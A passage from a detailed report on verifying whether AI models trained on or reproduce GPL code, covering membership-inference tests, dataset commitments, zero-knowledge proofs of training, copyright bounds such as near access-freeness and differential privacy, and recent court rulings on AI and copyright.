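A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the dataset. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the questions it hadn't seen also got a high CoDeC score. A model that learned from MIT-licensed plugins written in the GPL project's style might get a high CoDeC score on the project too. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%.

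### Why the false-positive rate is hard to know

All these tests need comparison files that the model wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can choose such files properly for a commercial model. In a dispute over the GPL parser, the relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the test would have flagged the parser if the developer had trained on the same data without it. Measuring that rate would take many training runs on data that the tester doesn't have.

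Testers therefore substitute other files. Code written after the training cutoff is certainly unseen, but it uses newer libraries and language features, so the model may predict it less well for that reason alone. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests did no better than guessing once researchers removed such differences. Files from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can only help with code published around that date.

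Another idea is to compare a published work with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne". The same could happen with the GPL parser if forum posts discuss its "bruised", "torn" and "lost" records.

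A developer can also attribute a positive result to a similar file. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag unseen items that closely resemble training items. If the test flags the GPL parser, the developer can reply that its model was trained on an MIT-licensed parser for the same format instead.

### Planted random strings

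The author of a parser can avoid these problems if she plants evidence before anyone collects her code. Suppose she draws a nine-digit number at random and puts it in a comment. Later she measures how surprising the model finds that number and ranks it among N numbers that she could equally well have drawn. For any given model, at most k of the N numbers can be among the k least surprising. If the number had no effect on the model's training, the chance that hers is one of them is therefore

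false-positive rate ≤ k / N.

If the number she drew ranks first out of a million, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. She doesn't have to retrain the model or find comparable files, because the numbers she didn't draw are a fair sample of unseen data.

This is a measurable version of the useless instructions that Owens advised companies to hide in their programs. The string must be meaningless so that nobody has a reason to write about it. Anyone who copies the parser may copy the comment too, so a positive result shows only that the model learned from some copy. That would be enough to refute a claim that the code was excluded from training. But a developer who strips comments before training would remove the string and keep the code, and an author can't plant a string in code that developers have already collected.

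Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An author can give her word choice a slight, secret bias and look for the same bias in the model's output, though code leaves less room for this than prose. She can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from her text, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

### What a negative result means

If the planted number ranks 400,000th out of a million, the model may never have seen it, or may have seen it once among trillions of tokens and retained nothing measurable. The tests can therefore provide evidence that a file was in the training data, but a negative result doesn't show that it was absent.

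Shetty and colleagues propose a test called PRISM that looks for positive evidence that a model did not train on a given dataset. The tester starts with a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset, for example because the model is older than the dataset. The tester then makes a second version of the reference model by training it on the dataset while also training it to imitate the suspect model. Next, the tester ranks the documents by how difficult they are for each of the three models. If the suspect model's ranking agrees more with the original reference model's than with the second version's, the suspect model probably didn't train on the dataset.

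The idea depends on training changing these rankings substantially. In one experiment, two related models that hadn't seen a set of Wikipedia articles produced rankings with a correlation of 0.84. After the researchers trained one of the models on the articles and other new text, the correlation fell to 0.25. PRISM gave the right answer for all the datasets they tested, and it can work with as few as 100 documents.

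The firm could use PRISM to check for a large GPL project that is newer than some capable reference model. It couldn't check for GPL code in general, because it would need a reference model that had never seen any, and that is the kind of model the firm is trying to find. A developer who trained on one GPL parser and left out the rest of the dataset would probably also pass. PRISM doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection either, because its 5% significance level accounts for variation between samples of documents but not between training runs.

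### Committing to a dataset

Only the developer can show that a file is absent, because that requires accounting for every file that is present. The developer can begin by publishing a commitment, a single hash that serves as the dataset's fingerprint. To compute it, the developer hashes every training file, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. Changing, adding or removing any file would change the fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't reveal the files.

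If the developer sorts the hashes first, it can also prove that a file is not in the dataset. Suppose the dataset has four files, with the hashes 14, 37, 62 and 90, and the GPL parser's hash is 51. The developer reveals 37 and 62 and shows that they are neighbors in the list, which leaves no place for 51. It also has to prove that the whole list is sorted. Even with the 528 million files in StarCoder2's 32 most popular languages, connecting one hash to the published fingerprint takes only about 29 other hashes, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million.

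The commitment doesn't prove that the model was trained on the dataset. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a clean dataset and train on a different one.

### Replaying parts of the training run

An inspector can check what a model was trained on by repeating some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives them to the inspector, along with the data and the training code. The inspector starts from one saved set of weights, trains on the files listed for the next interval, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved set. The two won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

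A dishonest developer could invent a training history, for example by claiming that the finished weights were the starting point. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the starting weights and the order of the files from hashes of the data. If the developer removes the GPL parser from the list, the order of the other files changes and no longer fits the saved weights. The inspector can check the order without retraining, since a model's memorization of a file is usually strongest right after training on it.

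In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code to one training interval, in an amount equal to 5% of that interval's data. The memory check missed the code because an inspector can't test files that aren't on the list. But the weights had changed unusually far during that interval, and replaying it exposed the addition. A few extra files would leave no such trace, and the researchers acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

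Choosing steps to replay at random doesn't solve this. If the inspector replays each step with probability r and the developer cheated in m steps, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − r)ᵐ.

An inspector who checks a random 1% of training steps has less than a 1% chance of missing a developer who cheated in 500 steps. But the inspector would miss a single dishonest step 99% of the time, and a developer needs only one step to train on a GPL-licensed parser.

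*Training Witnesses* also relies on random replays, but the developer produces the evidence during training. A separate program records fingerprints of the weights and the data at every step, replays some steps and signs the record. Checking the record afterward takes little compute. The guarantee holds only if the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The checker can confirm that a file was left out only by seeing the training data, which most commercial developers won't allow.

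### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. The developer translates the computation into a large system of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them. Anyone can check the finished proof, often in a fraction of a second, but producing it takes far more work than the computation itself.

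*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZKAudit that uses such proofs. The developer first commits to the dataset and the final weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the hidden data, and the developer returns the answer with another proof. In a copyright audit, the question was whether any training image resembled the copyright holder's image. For 1,020 pictures of flowers, the audit cost $108, about ten cents per picture. At the same price per file, auditing StarCoder2's 528 million files would cost more than $50 million.

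Proving the training itself is the larger obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10.1 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps. Kaizen would need about half a year to prove that many steps for the image network, and GPT-2 has twelve times as many weights. *zkDL* (2023) needs less than a second per step for a network of about the same size. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither system includes softmax, which language models use to turn their scores into probabilities. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) places proofs of training at the prototype stage.

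Two newer systems avoid this overhead by proving something else. One, by Liang and colleagues, handles models with up to 13 billion weights, at an estimated 131 seconds per proof. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses a text, and the system proves how well the model predicts it. If the auditor chose the GPL parser, the developer couldn't swap in another model for the test, but the result would be as hard to interpret as that of any other membership test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of provenance.

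*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, such as a hospital's patient records. The method is meant to show that the model couldn't have reached its final state without that dataset. This suits a hospital that wants to know whether a model was trained on its records, but it doesn't rule out that the model also learned from GPL code.

### Secure hardware and certification

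Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. If that program hashes every file it trains on, the signed statement can link the committed dataset to the finished weights. The processor runs the training directly instead of proving each step, so this approach should suit large models better than zero-knowledge proofs. But Namazi and colleagues caution that the hardware can leak secrets through side channels, such as the timing of its operations, and that everyone has to trust a central party. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds that secure hardware alone can't establish which data a developer used, and proposes combining it with commitments and proofs.

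A developer can also let an outside reviewer examine its data. The nonprofit Fairly Trained, for example, certifies AI developers that have permission to use their training data. The public has to trust the reviewer, so a certificate's value depends on how closely the reviewer looked. Someone who only reads a description of the dataset can miss GPL files that a search would find. A certificate that all the training data was licensed also wouldn't necessarily rule out GPL code, since that code comes with a license.

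Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that outside audits are often practical. The auditor needs rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and there may be nobody both sides trust.

| Check | What it shows | Who can rely on it | Cost | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The list of files hasn't changed since publication | Anyone | One hash per file, plus combining them | Independent of model size |
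| Replay, as in Choi and colleagues | The intervals checked fit the listed data | An inspector who sees the data and weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any replays | 1 billion weights |
| Signed record, as in *Training Witnesses* | The recorded steps probably fit the listed data | Anyone who trusts the recording program; for absence, only those who also see the data | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion weights |
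| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Training on the committed files produced the weights | Anyone | From under a second to 15 minutes per step | About 10 million weights |
| Secure hardware | A known program trained on the hashed files | Anyone who trusts the hardware | Suitable processors for the whole training run | No limit from proof size |
| Certification | A reviewer was satisfied with the evidence | Anyone who trusts the reviewer | The reviewer's time and access to secrets | Independent of model size |

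### The GPL parser in a committed dataset

Suppose zero-knowledge proofs become cheap enough for large models. A developer commits to its dataset and proves that training on these files, from random starting weights, produced the model. The random start matters because ZKAudit also allows training to begin from a public model, and the proof wouldn't cover any GPL code that the public model had learned. The developer then proves that none of its files has the same hash as any file on a list of ten million known GPL files. Several versions of the GPL parser could still be in the dataset:

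| File in the dataset | Does the check find it? |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of a parser on the list | Yes, whatever license label it has |
| The same parser with one extra blank line | No, because its hash is different |
| A Rust translation of the parser | No |
| An exact copy of a GPL parser that isn't on the list | No |

The developer could replace the hash comparison with a similarity test, as ZKAudit does for images. This would catch the extra blank line and perhaps some heavier edits, but it would take more computation. It still couldn't detect a GPL parser that was missing from the list and resembled nothing on it, because the proof shows only that the developer compared its files with the list correctly, not that the list is complete.

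Checking license labels instead of a list has a similar weakness. Akgül and colleagues propose including each source's license in the commitment, so a developer could prove it trained only on files with permitted labels. If someone had uploaded the GPL parser under the MIT license, the proof would be valid but the claim of training exclusion would be false.

The commitment is still useful because it preserves evidence. If the parser's author discovers the mislabeled copy two years after the model's release, she can ask the developer to prove whether that exact file was in the dataset. The developer can refuse, but it can't remove the file from the list without changing the published fingerprint.

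## Can the probability of copying be bounded mathematically?

A developer that has trained a model on GPL code can't promise that the model will never reproduce any of it, but might be able to prove that a copy is very unlikely. Such a proof compares the model with one that never learned from a protected work and limits how much more likely the real model is to copy that work. It doesn't trace an output to its sources or estimate the influence of individual files.

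### Near access-freeness

The first condition of this kind, near access-freeness (NAF), comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Take the GPL parser as the protected work. A "safe" model is one that the developer trained without it. The real model meets the condition with limit k if, for every prompt, each possible output is at most 2ᵏ times as likely from the real model as from the safe one. What holds for each output also holds for all the outputs that count as copies, taken together:

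P(copy | real model) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(copy | safe model).

Suppose the safe model would copy the parser with probability 10⁻¹², and k is 10. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the real model copies it with probability at most about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The safe model's probability is usually tiny, because the model would have to produce the author's wording by chance. But if the prompt contains the GPL parser and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will copy it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. Both models are also likely to write a checksum routine that the file format dictates. The condition limits only how much training on the work adds to the probability of copying.

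The safe probability of copying is hard to establish. A developer would need about three trillion outputs without a copy to confirm by sampling that it is as low as 10⁻¹². The developer can calculate a model's probability of writing one exact text, but a court may treat countless variations of that text as copies.

### Two models trained on separate halves

With one safe model for every protected work, a developer would need as many training runs as there are works. Vyas and colleagues get by with two. The developer splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. One of the two models is then safe for any given work. For each possible output, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. These numbers are invented:

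| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine from a GPL project in the first half | 0.3 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Routine from a GPL project in the second half | 10⁻¹² | 0.2 | 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Ordinary code | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | almost 1 |

The combined model almost never copies, even though each model often does. The lower values add up to about 0.7. After they are scaled to add up to 1, no output is more than 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as likely as under either model, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5. In general, if the lower values add up to Z, k is at most −log₂ Z, so k is small when the two models mostly agree.

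A developer can't calculate this for every possible long output, so Vyas and colleagues also describe a filter. A third model, trained on all the data, writes an answer, and the filter rejects it if it is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under this model as under either of the other two. They tried this on an image model after adding many copies of two pictures to its training data. With k set to 500, the filter rejected about 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy. Even a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ leaves the probability of an exact copy negligible, because they estimate that a safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. That estimate doesn't cover near copies.

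For text, Vyas and colleagues combined two language models one token at a time. With models of 350 million weights, k averaged 0.228 bits per token, so an allowance of 10 bits would cover about 44 tokens. The allowance grows with the length of a passage, but the safe model's probability of writing it shrinks faster, by about 3.2 bits per token. For a 50-token routine, the allowance is about 11 bits and the safe probability is about 2⁻¹⁶¹. A copy is extremely unlikely if these averages hold throughout the text, though the researchers acknowledge that they won't strictly hold. Code is probably more predictable than web text, which would make the safe probability larger.

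The probability of copying is harder to bound for a whole program. At ten tokens per line, a 600-line program has 6,000 tokens and an allowance of about 1,368 bits. If the limit applies only to the program as a whole, the model could use the entire allowance on one 50-token routine. The bound for that routine would be 2¹³⁶⁸ × 2⁻¹⁶¹, which is far above 1 and so rules out nothing. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting shorter stretches of the output instead.

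Splitting the data into two halves also doesn't meet the firm's condition. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), which introduced another way to fuse two such models, likewise divides the protected works between them. This protects each work separately, but both models are still trained on GPL code. If GPL projects in both halves use the same repair scheme, both models may assign it a high probability, and so will the combined model. The firm needs a comparison with a model trained without any GPL code.

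### A safe model trained on openly licensed text

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe model of roughly that kind. The researchers trained TinyComma, with 1.8 billion weights, only on openly licensed text from the Common Pile and paired it with Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model trained on unrestricted data. For each token, their method stays as close as possible to the large model's probabilities without moving more than a set distance from the small model's. It saves any unused allowance for later tokens. If the large model predicts the prompt suspiciously well compared with the small one, the allowance starts below zero, so the first words come mostly from the small model. This helps because copied passages tended to start near the beginning of an answer.

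The tests used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and TinyComma, the best reached a fluency score of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for TinyComma alone. In a separate test on biographies, 53% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for TinyComma. Writing took about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone. A system prompt that told the large model not to reproduce copyrighted material hardly reduced copying.

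The default version of the method limits the average difference between the models over all possible outputs. The simple multiplication by 2ᵏ requires a limit on the largest difference. With only an average limit, Vyas and colleagues must also assume that the actual difference rarely strays far from the average. In another version, He and colleagues limit the largest difference instead. This version did better on fluency but worse on facts.

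They warn that neither version certifies that an output is lawful, and that the guarantee holds only if the safe model is free of protected material. If a GPL parser with the wrong license label reached the safe model through the Common Pile, the method could reproduce it without exceeding its allowance.

### Copying within the limit

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy NAF and still copy. His first counterexample uses a training method that stores every work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches that description. Suppose the firm asks for a parser that grades damaged records as "bruised", "torn" or "lost". The prompt contains ideas but no code. Model 1, which trained on the GPL parser, returns it with probability 1. Model 2 never saw the parser and gives its exact text a probability of 10⁻¹². The lower of the two models' probabilities is therefore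 10⁻¹² for the GPL parser and 0 for every other output. Once the developer scales these values to add up to 1, the combined model returns the GPL parser every time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The two models overlap so little on this prompt that k is about 40, so the bound is true but useless, because 2⁴⁰ × 10⁻¹² is about 1. A developer also can't rely on an average k, because a few prompts can have a much higher one.

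The second counterexample keeps k small for every prompt. The safe model answers each prompt with a fair coin toss. The real model tosses a slightly biased coin, and the direction of the bias reveals one bit of the training data. With k at 0.1, the coin can land on heads 53.6% of the time if the bit is 1 and 46.4% if it is 0. One toss reveals almost nothing, but the majority of about a thousand tosses matches the bit 99% of the time. A patient user could recover the whole dataset this way. NAF limits each answer separately, but a coding agent may call its model thousands of times during one job.

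Nobody would build either model, and Cohen thinks NAF may still give useful protection in practice. But he discusses an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image model with a similar filter. Using a protected image's original caption, they got a copy in 0.40% of single attempts and in 13.64% of repeated attacks. With specially written prompts, the rates rose to 8.52% and 77.36%. The filter rejected a fixed share of images rather than every image above a fixed limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

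### A clean room for the user

Cohen proposes a definition, named after the human clean room, that covers everything a user does with the model, including repeated prompts and later edits. It builds on his comparison with a model trained on scrubbed data. The user is blameless at level β if, whichever work the developer removes from the training data, the user has at most probability β of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any other protected work with no trace in the data.

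A training method is clean at levels κ and β if every user whose probability of copying in the imagined clean room is at most β has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model. For example, if β is one in a billion and κ is one in a million, a firm with a one-in-a-billion chance of copying by accident in a clean-room session has at most a one-in-a-million chance of copying in a session with the real model.

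This definition excludes training methods that, like the one in the first counterexample, let people who know only a work's ideas obtain its expression. A firm isn't blameless if its agent opens the GPL parser during the job, so the firm still needs context exclusion.

Nobody can measure β, not even the user. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but admits he has no good argument for this beyond the observation that people routinely avoid copying.

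### Differential privacy

One known way to meet this definition is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training item can change the result. Take two datasets that are identical except for one item, which may be in either of them. For any set of possible results,

P(result | first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result | second dataset) + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. This method calculates each item's gradient separately and shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, so that no item can move the weights unusually far. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise hides most of what a single item contributed.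 Unlike NAF's limit, this one holds however many prompts the user tries, because it applies to the finished weights.

The guarantee applies to one item at a time, but the same copyrighted expression can appear in many items. Cohen therefore requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. Such a dataset can contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It can contain many parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright.

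In a golden dataset, removing a protected work removes at most one item. The blameless user would copy that work with a probability of at most β if the item were missing, so with the item present the probability is at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works that have some trace in the data, plus β for all the works that don't, gives

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

Cohen illustrates this with ε = 5, N = 200,000 and two users. One is a novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion, and the other is writing a wedding toast and accepts one in ten. The values of β printed in the paper don't follow from the theorem, even with δ at zero:

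| User | Accepted risk κ | β printed in the paper | β required by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Writer of a wedding toast | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Since e⁵ is about 148, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. With the printed value, the novelist's risk could be 30 times what she accepts. For the wedding toast, the printed value gives a limit of about 30, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. The corrected β for the toast is still within the range that Cohen considers achievable, but the novelist's is tens of millions of times too small.

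The factor N makes the bound very pessimistic because it treats every work in the data as equally at risk. Cohen suggests counting only works whose ideas overlap with what the user is making, though this needs further assumptions. If the training data contained ten parsers for the firm's format and β were 10⁻⁹, the risk of copying one of them would be at most about 1.5 in a million.

That guarantee would be useful, but it depends on the data being golden. The fifty copies of a GPL function that leave-one-out influence scores missed also weaken this guarantee. A developer can apply the inequality once for each copy, but each application multiplies the limit by e⁵, so fifty applications multiply it by e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸.

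The firm's condition has the same problem on a larger scale, because it covers all GPL code at once. Differential privacy hides what any one item contributed, but the model can still learn what many items have in common. So differential privacy can't show that the model would have been about as likely to produce the parser without any GPL code in its training data.

### What a bound is worth in a copyright case

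Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) that NAF misunderstands the legal role of access. Their point that a copier can't excuse himself by showing he could have found the material elsewhere applies here too. If a NAF model reproduces the GPL parser after training on it, the developer gains nothing by pointing out that a safe model might have written the same code.

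Cohen agrees that this defense fails. In his view, NAF helps only by making similar output less likely. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) also credits NAF with addressing how likely a model is to produce infringing output in the future. Like a manufacturer's failure rate, such a bound helps a firm decide whether to use the model, but it is no defense against an author who has already found her code in the firm's product.

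A developer who never trained on the work is in a stronger position. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* compares this with *Selle v. Gibb*, in which the Bee Gees presented a tape of themselves composing "How Deep Is Your Love". The developer would still have to show that the training data contained nothing derived from the work, such as a Rust translation of the GPL parser.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that both NAF and differential privacy are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They are too strict because copyright lets people use ideas, facts and methods from a protected work, and sometimes its expression, as in a parody. If only the GPL parser uses a particular repair method, a safe model trained without that parser will rarely use that method, so NAF will suppress it even in entirely new code.

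NAF and differential privacy are too lenient because expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not on the photograph could still produce an image that infringes her copyright. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) also points out that copying infringes only if the copied material is protected and no exception, such as fair use, applies. Neither method tests for these conditions.

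Cohen accepts these points but considers reducing copyright to privacy a straw man, because he wants conditions sufficient to prevent copying. Such conditions can be stricter than necessary, which leaves room for improvement, but they fail if they are too lenient. His definition therefore removes derivative works along with the original, and his theorem requires golden data.

For a firm that wants no influence from GPL code at all, the strictness is partly an advantage.

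### Making the training data golden

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* also doubts that developers can remove every duplicate and every similar work, as NAF requires. Some datasets that developers had described as deduplicated contained examples repeated more than 60,000 times.

As a partial remedy, Vyas and colleagues suggest that if no work appears in more than m items, the developer can divide the data into m + 1 parts and train a model on each. For each work, at least one part will then contain no copy of it. A function with fifty copies would require 51 models, each trained on about 2% of the data. A developer who knew where all the copies were could put them in the same half and need only two models, but similarity tools don't find every copy.

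Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch. He thinks building one with tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive. The developer could, for example, commission new work or license data with a record of what each item derives from. A dataset of that size could be enough to fine-tune an existing model. If a few works still appear in it more than once, the others are still protected.

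### Private training by 2026

Google has trained a complete language model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google's researchers gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples and found no case where it continued with the original text, exactly or nearly. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some of its training data.

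The privacy guarantee makes a model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 40%. Its developers say VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier, so a model like it is unlikely to be able to write the firm's parser.

The formal guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is also weaker for whole programs than the low ε suggests. A GPL parser of 6,000 tokens would fill about six sequences. The training mixture also repeats some documents up to seven times, and each repetition counts separately, so the parser could take up 42 sequences. That would raise the factor from e² to e⁸⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁶. Even with perfectly golden data and N = 200,000, the term N × δ alone would be about 0.00002, so the novelist couldn't reduce her risk to one in a billion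 by being more careful.

Fine-tuning is much easier. Grigorenko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion weights, on the company's internal code. The quality of its completions, as scored by a second model, rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with differential privacy and to 0.75 without it. Membership inference became much harder, with the AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.61. But the private model also trained on only a hundredth as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the privacy method.

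They used an ε of about 30, which they consider good practical protection. Cohen's formula multiplies by e³⁰, or about 10¹³, so even with a single protected work and a β of 10⁻⁹, the upper limit on the probability of copying is about 10,000. That limit is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee also covers only the internal code used for fine-tuning. Mellum had already been trained on more than 4 trillion tokens of public code without differential privacy, and a public GPL parser would most likely be in that data.

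## What do courts, vendors and open-source projects accept instead of proof?

Nobody can yet prove to the firm's lawyer that a strong coding model wrote the parser without drawing on GPL code. Judges still have to rule on code like this, vendors sell it with a promise to pay if someone sues, and open-source maintainers have to decide whether to accept it.

### Doe v. GitHub and the missing notices

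The programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI complained that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code without the author's name, copyright notice and license terms that came with it. US law calls these details copyright management information. Section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids intentionally removing or altering them without permission.

Skadden's *Ruling on motion to dismiss sheds light* (2023) explains that open-source licenses generally don't restrict how people use the code, so the programmers couldn't argue that training on it was an infringing use. They chose this law so that they could rely on conditions the licenses do impose. Eleven of the licenses GitHub offers require attribution, a copyright notice and a copy of the license.

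The Ninth Circuit rejected the DMCA claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller reasoned that a notice can be removed only from an existing copy, and that Copilot, as the complaint describes it, creates new works that never had a notice. The court held that someone who makes a new work without the information "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*).

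Under this reading, if the firm has its agent open the GPL parser, delete the notice at the top and save the rest, that counts as removal from an existing copy. If the model writes the same lines from memory without the notice, that does not count as removal under the ruling. The finished files could be identical, and only the session log would show which had happened.

CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a comment from a trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, notes that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, but a plaintiff must also allege facts that show the removal.

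The programmers also argued that the defendants stripped the notices while preparing the code for training. This theory fits the statute better, because a file collected for training is an existing copy. The judges treated it as forfeited and refused to consider it, writing that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." A plaintiff who pleads the theory properly could therefore still bring it.

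The judges in this case worked from the complaint alone, so no court has found whether Copilot copied these programmers' code. They also did not decide whether its output infringes copyright, because the complaint contained no infringement claim. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision says generating code may be infringement. So what Miller calls a "new work" can still be an unlawful copy.

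Two contract claims remain before the trial court. One alleges that the defendants broke the open-source licenses, and the other concerns the sale of licensed material. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, stresses that the appeals court didn't decide whether anyone had honored the licenses. The GPL parser's author could still sue the firm for ordinary infringement.

Training itself can also be unlawful in the United States. Two weeks after the GitHub ruling, another appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over a former rival in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Open-source programmers would find it harder to argue that training is unlawful, for the reason Skadden gives.

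### Do a model's weights contain what it memorized?

In November 2025, a court in London and a court in Munich gave opposite answers to this question within a week.

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, in London. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy". The High Court accepted that such a copy can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but the judge found that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She called them purely the product of patterns learned in training (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

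The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce them, and the court held that both storing the lyrics in the weights and printing them in an answer infringed copyright. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges left open how memorization works in detail because it was enough that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models".

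The same court went further in July 2026, in a case over six pop songs that the music generator Suno had trained on. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that Suno blamed GEMA's elaborate prompting for the outputs' resemblance to the songs. GEMA had repeated some prompts more than 100 times, but the court considered them simple and open-ended and held Suno responsible for the results. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the picture or song (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)).

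The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes a direct contradiction between the Munich and London rulings. They do conflict on the nature of weights, but the courts were also answering different questions. The London judge asked whether a model becomes an infringing copy because its training exposed the weights to infringing copies. The Munich judges asked about particular lyrics that the model reproduced on request. A court could hold that a model isn't a copy of everything it learned from and still find that it contains the few works it can recite.

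Neither case involved source code, but the difference between the rulings could matter a lot for the GPL, because the license's main conditions apply when someone passes on a copy. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and the model writes out the GPL parser in response to a short prompt. On the Munich view, the company has arguably distributed the parser and would need to follow the GPL, while on the London view it has distributed only learned patterns. The Munich approach gives the parser's author a way to show that a model contains her code, but it doesn't give the firm a way to show that the code is absent.

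Higher courts may change all of this. OpenAI has appealed, and the Suno judgment isn't final. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 because the legal point could affect AI models and software generally, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's highest court is also considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over Gemini. An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

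### Vendors that promise to pay

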